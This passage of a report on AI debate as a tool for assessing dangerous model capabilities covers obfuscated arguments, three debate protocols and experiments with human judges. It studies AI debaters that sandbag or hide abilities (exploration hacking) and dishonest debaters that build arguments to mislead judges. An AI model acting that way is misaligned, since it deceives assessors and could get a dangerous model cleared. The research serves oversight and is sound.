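Opposing rewards can also encourage the wrong kind of effort. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the critic's length, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. A 150-word limit prevented this, but they note that it could also stop a critic from explaining a real flaw properly. An attack with 30 steps could easily need more than 150 words.

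### Evidence from outside the debate

Buhl and colleagues suggest checking for exploration hacking by training one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater had been avoiding its best arguments, its opponent should learn to beat it more often, so if it keeps winning as often as before, that is some evidence that it was already doing its best. But an opponent that starts as a copy of the same model may avoid the same arguments, and one that starts as a weaker model may never become good enough to show that the fixed debater was holding back. Further training can also fail to bring out an ability that a model has.

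They also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model and using the best ones to estimate how well the debater should be able to do. A debater that did worse than this would look suspicious. However, one that matched the estimate could still be hiding abilities the trusted model lacks, and those matter most when the assessed model is the stronger of the two.

White-box evidence, which comes from a model's internal workings rather than its behaviour, could avoid this circularity more directly because it does not require the model to cooperate. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that ensuring full effort will need new white-box techniques. Taylor and colleagues found probes promising for detecting sandbagging, but the team using them had trouble interpreting, calibrating and validating the results. Researchers also cannot easily tell whether a probe that works on models built to hide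 an ability will work on one that decides to hide it. Until they can, a debater could reasonably use a probe's warning to ask for more elicitation, but the absence of a warning would be weak evidence that the model is doing its best.

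## Arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

An honest debater may correctly judge that a claim is false yet still lose because it cannot find the mistake in its opponent's argument. The judge decides the debate on one small claim, so the honest debater has to steer the debate to a claim that is wrong. The fourth premise was that the honest debater can do this. The main evidence against that premise comes from experiments at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, in which people played the debaters.

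### What went wrong when people debated physics

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics and the judges did not. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They chose this threshold because they were looking for a clear advantage for honesty rather than a small statistical edge.

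At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. This did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on it. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or replied with new ones. Each time a set of rules failed, the researchers worked out why and changed it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the problems they had found and the rules they had added, which included these:

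| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| A debater avoids questions about its weak points | Both sides list their claims, each round moves to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
| A debater changes what an ambiguous phrase means | Cross-examination of earlier copies of the debater |
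| A debater keeps returning to the same pointless question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs part of the debater's score |
| A debater overstates how sure it is | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The last rule was necessary because picking a winner rewards exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look better in 98 cases out of 100 than one who says 98%. The new scoring penalises the other two cases heavily enough that exaggerating loses on average.

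In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI safety research, Barnes explained why debaters must give up points to choose the debate's direction. An honest debater who has spotted a mistake can give up points several times, because it recovers them when the debate reaches the mistake. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a mistake. The judge does not have to guess which expert to believe, because the debaters know which mistake is real.

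That only works if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes ran into this problem while arguing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the water would go equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that the Bernoulli argument was flawed but could not say which step was wrong.

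A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing anyway. The researchers did not want to rely on that, because they doubted that judges could weigh two large arguments against each other in a subject the judges did not understand. Barnes and Christiano later built similar arguments on purpose. They thought they could do this for every physics question they had been studying, and they had no rule that would fix the problem.

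### What makes an argument obfuscated

An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano describe it more exactly:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a debater who examines steps without knowing where to look is unlikely to find a flaw.
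- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A long argument does not necessarily meet the last condition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) discusses misleading arguments that take a lot of explanation to refute, which a dishonest debater can use to stall until the judge loses patience. The honest debater knows what is wrong with them and would win with more time. A vague argument may not meet the condition either, because cross-examination can often establish what it means. If an argument is merely technical, the honest debater can point to the faulty step, but the judge may not understand why it is faulty, which is a problem for the fifth premise instead.

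Logic provides a recipe for obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. It picks some unrelated statement A that neither debater can confirm or rule out, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F, so at least one must be false. If A is true, only the second is false. If A is false, only the first is false, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The honest debater cannot tell which claim is the false one. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim by splitting it in the same way. It picks another unknown statement B and replaces A with B → A and (B → A) → A. Doing the same for the second claim gives four claims, of which one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which half to attack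 each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

The recipe for physics is looser. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then does the same with many more sub-claims. Either it ends up defending something true, or it collects enough false assumptions for the wrong answer to follow from them.

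### A number that both debaters know is composite

A composite number has factors other than 1 and itself, but one can prove that a number is composite without finding any of them. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation does not give its factors, 7 and 13.

Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly show that it is composite, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it is prime. In a version of the example from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor.

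At most two of these claims are false, since the number has only two prime factors. If there are 1,000 intervals and each seems equally likely to hold a factor, the honest debater has at most a 0.2% chance of picking a false claim. It cannot do better by thinking harder. A debater that could always tell which interval held a factor could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing that interval.

The honest debater can instead present its own proof, consisting of the calculation and an argument that the test is reliable. Its opponent can reply that the proof contains a mistake but claim not to know where. The reply is weak here because the proof is short enough to check in full, and a mistake in it should be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano therefore do not think this example would make debate fail in practice, but they worry about subjects where the judge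 cannot tell how hard a mistake would be to find.

### Why "there must be a mistake somewhere" settles nothing

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can truthfully say that it probably has a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether the chance of a flaw is small enough to ignore.

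Checking a sample of steps hardly helps if an unsound argument would have only one wrong step. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and a judge checks 50 at random. The judge would miss a single wrong step 95% of the time. A judge who initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound should therefore raise that only to 51.3% after finding no errors. If an unsound argument would have 100 wrong steps, checking 50 would expose it more than 99% of the time.

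The important property is therefore the argument's sensitivity, meaning how easily a few wrong sub-claims can overturn its conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must not support it, so an opponent who checks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error is enough to overturn it, and a random check may have only a 2% chance of finding that error.

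A judge that refused to believe any argument that a single error would overturn could also reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, and each had around 30 claims before they were halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the claims at the end, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

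They also found that experts can often be confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. An expert may rely on intuition from having seen many similar problems. Similarly, someone who has tested many AI models might be confident, and correct, that a new one can complete a task, without being able to say which of the failed tests was misleading.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between AI systems with limited computing power can be trusted only if a debater could find a flaw by searching the argument at random. The argument has to be either small enough to search or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many errors. This reduces the complexity class of problems that debate can handle from NEXP to MA, roughly the problems for which a debater can write out a complete proof and the judge can check it using random choices.

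### A 40-step task that the model can do one step at a time

Suppose a debater argues that a model can complete a 40-step attack on a test network in at least 10% of attempts, because it can do every step. The assessors tested each step 20 times, starting each test from the point a successful attacker would have reached. The model passed all 800 tests, but it cannot complete the attack.

Luck is not a plausible explanation. Let P be the model's chance of completing all 40 steps in a row. If the steps are independent and the tests reproduce the conditions of a real attempt, the model's chance of passing every test is P²⁰. If P is 10%, that is one in 10²⁰. More likely, the test conditions differ from those of a real attempt. For example, the model might need a password at step 31 that it found at step 4. If the assessors supplied the password when they tested step 31, they would not have seen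 that the model loses track of it in a full attempt. Every test result would be correct, and the mistake would be inferring that the model can do the steps one after another.

An earlier step can affect any later one, so there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of steps where something like this could go wrong. The honest opponent may know that models often lose track of information during long tasks, but not which pair causes the problem here. It can argue only that something probably goes wrong somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could make the same argument about a model that can complete the attack.

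Testing more single steps would not find the flaw, but a full attempt would expose it even if nobody knew where to look. The honest opponent should therefore ask for a witness, meaning a full attempt that succeeds. Twenty-nine failed full attempts would be enough to refute the argument for that prompt and those tools. The other debater could still suggest a different prompt, but would need a new reason to expect it to work.

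If a full attempt is impossible, the opponent can ask for longer partial ones. Testing steps 1 to 20 together and steps 21 to 40 together covers 380 of the 780 pairs of steps. Adding a test of steps 11 to 30 raises that to 480. These tests miss the remaining 300 pairs, which tend to be farther apart and may be the most likely to cause trouble, because the model has longer to forget what it learned.

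### Two hundred approaches that all fail

Suppose a debater argues that a model cannot complete the attack because the assessors tried 200 approaches, each with a different combination of prompt, tools and fine-tuning, and all failed. This argument needs 201 claims to be true, one for each approach plus the claim that no other permitted approach would work. The flaw could be that the assessors badly tested an approach that works, perhaps by ending the run when the agent gave up, or that they left a working approach off the list.

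Barnes and colleagues describe a similar problem in mathematics. The honest debater has an argument that a binary string with some property must exist, but does not know which string has it. The dishonest debater divides the possible strings into cases and claims that no case contains one. If the honest debater attacks a random half each time, it will almost never reach the right string. In a debate about abilities, the honest debater might have good indirect evidence that some approach works, such as the model's success at similar tasks, but not know which one.

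Further tests could find a mistake in the list. If one of the 200 approaches works 10% of the time, 29 attempts at each would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. That would take 5,800 attempts, or 580 billion tokens at 100 million tokens per attempt. If the assessors can retest only ten approaches and have no reason to suspect any of them more than the others, they have a 5% chance of including the one that works. An honest opponent who can narrow down which approaches might work improves those odds, and would win the debate by showing that one of them repeatedly succeeds at the required rate.

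Retesting would not reveal an approach that is missing from the list. If the opponent cannot think of the missing approach either, it can still question the search as a whole. It might ask the assessors to run the same search on another model that is known to have the ability but shows it only when given an unusual prompt, which the assessors have not seen. If they miss the ability, the judge has a reason to trust their original negative result less, even though nobody has found the flaw in it. This comparison is useful only if the ability is about as hard to find in both models. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a related idea for mathematical problems, in which one debater sets the other a question to which it secretly knows the answer.

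A true claim that a model lacks an ability would often have to rest on a list like this too, and a dishonest opponent could say that one of the 200 tests must have gone wrong. The verdict then depends on the judge's default answer. If that is "cannot", an obfuscated argument can lead the judge to clear a dangerous model.

### When running the model solves the problem

If an attempt takes an hour on a closed test network, the assessors can run the whole task and see what happens, so the debaters do not need to find the flaw in the 40-step argument. Short runs help less with the 200-approach argument, because they can expose a mistake about any approach on the list but cannot show that the list is complete.

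Some tasks take too long to test. An attack that unfolds over three months would outlast a testing period as short as SecureBio's, even if the assessors ran every attempt at once. Others cost too much to test, as 5,800 long attempts might. And nobody should let a model attack a working hospital or help make a real pathogen to find out whether it can. A successful run might also reveal dangerous information to others.

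Assessors can run a proxy task instead, but repeating it does not show whether it is a good guide to the real task. Obfuscation is therefore most troublesome for tasks that assessors cannot run. Debate is also most useful to developers for these tasks, since for a quick and harmless task they could often learn more by running the model than by holding a debate.

### Reasons to think that the problem is smaller than it looks

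The experimental evidence for obfuscation is thin. Barnes told Filan that the researchers had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters could use it. They had written some obfuscated arguments, looked them over and judged that the flaws would be hard to find. A reader of *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that this had not been done systematically. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, which makes the finding sound firmer than Barnes did. In AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a set of debate questions on which obfuscation succeeds is still listed as something for researchers to develop. The examples from logic and factoring show that obfuscated arguments can exist, but nobody knows how often a debater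 could make one about an AI model's abilities.

Arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find may be hard to make. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the dishonest debater has to spread a small chance of error over many claims. This is easy with prime factors but might be difficult in most subjects, and researchers might be able to identify the subjects where it is easy. A debate about abilities also restricts the dishonest debater, because much of the evidence is test records that it did not write and the assessors can check.

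A judge might also learn to recognise suspicious arguments. Barnes told Filan that an unnecessarily complicated argument about mechanics might look fishy, because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looked like. Assessors of a model stronger than any before it may be closer to Barnes's position in quantum physics, although they would have more experience with arguments about test results than with ones about the science behind the task.

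The honest debater may be able to avoid fragile arguments. It could show that the model also fails a much easier 10-step version, and that it gets stuck even when an expert helps it through the hardest parts, rather than relying on 200 failures. One bad test would not overturn that case. Li and colleagues argue that people should be very suspicious of arguments that depend on many uncertain judgments and that one error could overturn. Later debate protocols build this suspicion into their rules, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs rejects some true claims as a result. If a rejected claim is a correct warning about a task that nobody can safely run, the developer could release a dangerous model, unless the default verdict is "can".

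## Debate protocols designed against such arguments, applied to capability claims

Since 2023, researchers have designed three debate protocols that aim to protect an honest debater from obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. In all three, Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to expose it if it is false. Each protocol restricts the kinds of argument Alice can win with, and these restrictions rule out some of the most natural arguments about what a model can or cannot do.

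### Writing out the whole argument

In the debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, the debaters spelled out only the parts of an argument that the debate reached. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, make Alice write out everything at the start. The name means that neither the honest debater nor the judge needs an unrealistic amount of time. The protocol has four steps:

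1. Everyone agrees on a procedure for answering the question, which may be a set of instructions in ordinary language.
2. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step.
3. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier steps it depends on.
4. The judge checks that step. Alice wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself and comparing the results. For a procedure with T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not depend on the length of the procedure.

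A second version allows for people who disagree. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, several people look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

In this version, small errors in individual judgments can add up to a larger error in the final answer. Let K be the largest factor by which they can grow. If K is 10, an error of one percentage point in each judgment can shift the probability of the final answer by up to ten points. The number of human judgments the protocol needs grows with K², so the protocol saves little work when the conclusion is sensitive to small errors in many judgments.

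The main condition is that Alice can write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that for a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. An AI system might also reach a correct answer by a computation that can't be written out in a checkable form of practical length, a problem the 2023 paper leaves open.

A developer could use this protocol to check test records. The agreed procedure might be to try 200 approaches 29 times each, never end a run just because the agent gives up, and count the successes. Alice would submit the full logs, and Bob could point to a run that ended early or a success the grader recorded as a failure. The debate would then settle whether the assessors had followed the procedure, but not whether the procedure was thorough enough, unless Alice could also write out a checkable argument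 that it was.

A claim that a model has an ability needs a much shorter argument. The paper includes a version in which Alice first proposes a solution and then argues that it is correct. For an ability claim, the solution would be a prompt and a set of recorded runs, and Alice would argue step by step that the rules allowed the prompt and that enough of the runs succeeded.

### How little the judge has to read

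In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how much of such a transcript a judge has to read. If a computation consists of s simple logical operations, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The judge reads log₂ s bits in which Bob names the disputed operation, then three bits giving Alice's values for that operation's output and two inputs. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits in any debate.

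For a million-bit input, that minimum is about 20 bits. If the computation takes a trillion operations, 43 bits are enough. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save at most a few bits.

These figures measure how much the judge reads and assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice writes "fails" next to each of 200 approaches and concludes that they all fail. Combining the 200 entries takes 199 operations, so the judge needs to read only about 11 bits. But Bob still has to know which entry is false, and checking it could require running the model 29 times.

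### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not require Bob to find the flaw. It also lets Alice spell out only the part of her argument that the debate reaches. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims.
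3. Bob estimates how likely every combination of true and false sub-claims is.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that sub-claim, until they reach one that the judge can decide.

The scoring compares Bob's probability for each claim with the probability that his estimates for its parts imply. Alice wins points from Bob if the two probabilities differ in the direction she predicted, and loses points to him if they differ in the other direction. The last comparison is with the judge's own answer. The points at stake grow each round, so if Bob lies early and later returns to the truth, Alice gains more from catching the change than she lost before it.

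Suppose Alice offers 200 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 0.5% chance of being it, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. To score, Alice has to name a sub-claim for which his estimate is badly wrong. Whichever she picks, his estimate is probably off by only half a percentage point, so an obfuscated argument gains her almost nothing.

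An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her sub-claims and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. With ρ = 4, a 1% chance of error in each sub-claim means at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on all 200 sub-claims being true, and each independently has a 1% chance of being false, there is an 87% chance that at least one is false.

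Under these conditions, an honest Alice can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with d rounds. If she sometimes lies, Bob has a strategy that lowers her average score roughly in proportion and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. False claims should therefore lose whether or not the argument is stable. True claims with unstable arguments also lose, because the protocol cannot distinguish them from false ones.

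The original proof wrongly defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors corrected this to the overall probability of each sub-claim, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Prover-estimator debate is a poor fit for a decision about one dangerous model. Its guarantee applies to average scores over many questions, so it does not cover any single debate. Bob's strategy also needs computing power that grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each breakdown. With 200 sub-claims at once, that would be 2⁶⁰⁰, so Alice would have to divide her argument into small groups of sub-claims.

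The debaters also need similar abilities. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving wrote that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against. A developer therefore could not rely on the guarantee if the assessed model played Alice and a weaker model played Bob.

Barnes commented that the technical work was impressive but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The protocol rejects arguments in which every step has to be right, whether they are honest or dishonest. Barnes did not think it solved the original examples, where the problem was to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones.

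The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Constructing that strategy requires knowing the right answers, so training has to find one some other way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on questions about long reading passages. The copies failed to learn truthful debate and instead settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

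Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what this kind of training can teach, and say that scale alone does not explain it. But the model was so weak that before training it sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match the right answers instead of to win the game. The experiment is a reason not to assume that training will find the equilibrium, but it provides little evidence about the behavior of much larger models.

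### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Everyone has agreed in advance on a rule for combining the answers, such as "the claim is true if most of the papers support it". Bob then has two possible moves:

- He can show that Alice's argument is more sensitive to errors than the rules allow, in which case she loses immediately.
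- He can pick a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that he calculates from the combining rule, and continue the debate on that sub-claim.

After d levels, the judge checks the sub-claim they have reached, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ. Call a set of sub-claims critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

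ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in each critical set sum to at least 1

Bob then picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a critical set, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them, even if he does not know where the error is.

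If a majority of the published papers decides a claim and Alice says that two thirds support it, a random check has about a one in four chance of finding an error when the claim is false, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion requires all n sub-claims to be true, each sub-claim is a critical set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = n. This is the same ρ as in the corrected definition of stability.

At each level, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a false claim to a false sub-claim, so his chance of catching Alice after d levels is at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1/64, and Bob would catch a false claim at least once in 191 independent debates with at least 95% probability. If every claim were broken into 99 sub-claims, checking every sub-claim at the third level would take 970,299 checks.

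Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every question, and each debater's honest strategy works whatever the other does. The protocol may also work with a weak Bob, since a simple program could calculate the weights and make the random choice, and it would have no hidden knowledge to withhold. This could help when the developer does not trust any system as strong as the assessed model, although the judge must still be able to check the last sub-claim.

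Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn only by asking the judge about individual sub-claims. If every breakdown has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a method that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. With fewer, there is some critical set that the method would probably miss, so it could not reliably distinguish a true claim from a false one that differed only on that set.

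The method in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) has a similar limit, though it uses no opponent. A single AI system proves that it carried out a computation correctly, and a checker verifies a few of the human judgments or database entries that it relied on. This works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of those answers were wrong. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for every computation, because some results depend on every answer being right. For arguments that are robust to errors, random checks might therefore provide much of the scrutiny that a developer would want from an opponent.

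### The sensitivity of claims about abilities

Li and colleagues do not discuss claims about AI abilities. The calculations below are a new application of their definition and quantify the difference between showing that a model can do something and showing that it cannot.

| Argument | ρ | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a single false sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| "This approach works, and here it is" | 1 | 1 |
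| "The model lacks a skill that the task requires" | 1 | 1, if the judge can check the claim whole |
| "The model can do all 40 steps" | 40 | 119 |
| "All 200 approaches fail" | 200 | 598 |

The first and last arguments use the same combining rule, that the model has the ability if at least one approach works. Suppose Alice says that approach 83 works. Her conclusion stands as long as she is right about that approach, so every critical set includes it. Bob can put a weight of 1 on it and 0 on everything else, which gives ρ = 1. If she instead says that all 200 approaches fail, a single success would overturn her conclusion, so each approach needs a weight of 1 and ρ = 200.

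One random check would then catch a single false entry with probability 1/200. The 598 checks in the table assume that Bob chooses independently each time, so he may pick the same approach twice. If he never repeated an approach, 190 checks would be enough, and 200 would make him certain. Debate therefore requires almost as many checks as going through the whole list. By the lower bound, any method that relied on such checks and was right 95% of the time would need at least 180. At 29 attempts per check, that is 5,220 attempts, compared with 5,800 to retest everything.

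Suppose the rules allow a sensitivity of at most 20. Alice then loses as soon as she presents the list of 200, even if every approach on it fails. She could avoid this by sorting the approaches into 10 groups of 20, since the first breakdown would have ρ = 10 and the second ρ = 20. But Bob would have a 1/10 chance of picking the right group and a 1/20 chance of picking the right approach within it, or 1/200 overall. Catching her would take at least as many debates as before, so a judge has to consider the sensitivity of the whole argument as well as that of each breakdown.

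The list also needs one more sub-claim, that no other permitted approach would work. Adding it raises ρ only to 201, but it may be the weakest part of the argument, and a uniformly random choice would select it about 0.5% of the time.

### An ability claim without a witness

An ability claim can be just as fragile if Alice has no recorded success to show. If she argues that a model can complete an attack because it can do all 40 steps, one false sub-claim defeats her, so ρ = 40. A limit of 20 would also rule out this argument, even when the model can complete the attack.

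Random checks of the sub-claims could also miss a flaw in the rule that combines them. In the earlier example, the model could do every step separately, so all 40 sub-claims were true, but it lost track of a password during a full attempt. Li and colleagues require a combining rule that people can verify and that always gives the right conclusion from the right answers. The rule in the example, that a model that can do each step can do the whole task, does not meet this requirement.

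Alice could add a sub-claim for each of the 780 pairs of steps, but that would raise ρ to 820 and still leave out problems that involve three or more steps. A set of successful full attempts would bring ρ down to 1, but Alice can't provide one for a task that nobody can safely run, such as making a real pathogen.

### Inability arguments with low sensitivity

The lower bound applies when the judge can learn about the sub-claims only one at a time. Alice can sometimes do better by giving a single reason why all the approaches fail, such as that the model cannot remember a password for more than an hour. This reason is one sub-claim, so it has ρ = 1.

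The judge probably cannot check the whole claim at once, though. It contains two claims, that the model lacks this skill and that no permitted approach avoids the need for it. Both must be true, so splitting the claim this way gives ρ = 2.

The claim that the model lacks the skill is also a claim of inability, but about a smaller task. This helps if the smaller task is quick and harmless, because assessors could run thousands of memory tests. The tests might still miss the skill if assessors use the wrong prompt or the model hides it.

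The claim that every approach requires the skill covers all permitted ways of using the model, so defending it may require another long list. For instance, a prompt that tells the model to save passwords in a file could make up for its poor memory. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case raised a similar objection to its claim that severe harm requires stealth.

Alice could also use evidence that does not all have to be right. Suppose she presents 12 tests, such as a shorter version of the attack and an attempt with expert help, and everyone accepts that the model lacks the ability if most of the tests indicate this. If 8 of the 12 do, at least two of those 8 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Bob gives each of the 8 a weight of 1/2, so ρ = 4.

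This argument easily passes a limit of 20, but its combining rule is much less certain. If every permitted approach fails, the model cannot do the task, but it might fail most of the 12 tests and still be able to do it. Alice has made her argument less sensitive by weakening the link between the evidence and the conclusion.

The tests may also share a cause of error. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that anyone who treats pieces of evidence as independent needs some reason to believe they are. If there is a 10% chance that the model is sandbagging, and sandbagging would spoil all 12 tests, more tests of the same kind cannot bring the risk of a wrong conclusion below 10%.

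### What a rejected argument means

When Alice loses because her argument is unstable, her claim may still be true. The prover-estimator paper describes rejecting unstable arguments as erring on the side of safety. That is true if Alice is arguing that a model cannot do something dangerous, because the developer would keep its safeguards. But if she is arguing that the model can, rejecting her argument could lead the developer to remove them.

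A developer could reduce this problem by holding two debates, with Alice defending the ability claim in one and the inability claim in the other. If she won only one, the developer would have evidence for that claim. If she lost both, neither claim would have met its burden of proof, and the default verdict would apply. She could often lose both when the claims concern dangerous tasks that nobody can run, because the ability claim has no witness and the inability claim rests on a long list.

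All three protocols also rely on the judge to decide the last sub-claim correctly. The second version of doubly-efficient debate allows for people who disagree, but its guarantee treats their typical answer as the right one. Suppose the last sub-claim is whether some unfinished attack code would have worked, and most judges wrongly think it would not. Bob could then lose even after leading the debate to the right sub-claim.

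## Experiments with human judges

The fifth premise was that the judge recognises a flaw once the honest debater points it out. Since 2022, researchers have tested this on more than a thousand people, using questions about stories, public health, technology and detective mysteries, and the first results were discouraging.

### Two early experiments in which arguments did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a reading test about long stories, most of them science fiction of about 5,000 words. Professional writers read each story and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three supporting excerpts. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to look through the story and choose between the two answers. In some rounds the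 workers also saw the excerpts, and in others they saw both the excerpts and the arguments.

The excerpts made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. A quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments. The writers argued independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing argument. The experiment therefore hardly tested the fifth premise.

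Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts alone. With the arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. The arguments also made no reliable difference when the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

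In both experiments, judges had to divide their time between the arguments and the story. Assessors of a model stronger than any available expert have no such text to consult. Later researchers came closer to that situation by hiding the story from the judge.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Only the debaters could read the story. They wrote up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

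Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges were not simply reading most of it through the debates. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project, when a somewhat different group was taking part.

The judges' errors are better evidence about the fifth premise than the averages are. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about 6% of all debates, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, which is the debater's failure rather than the judge's. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides. Some debates had more than one of these problems. Judges were also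 overconfident at the top of the scale, as they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

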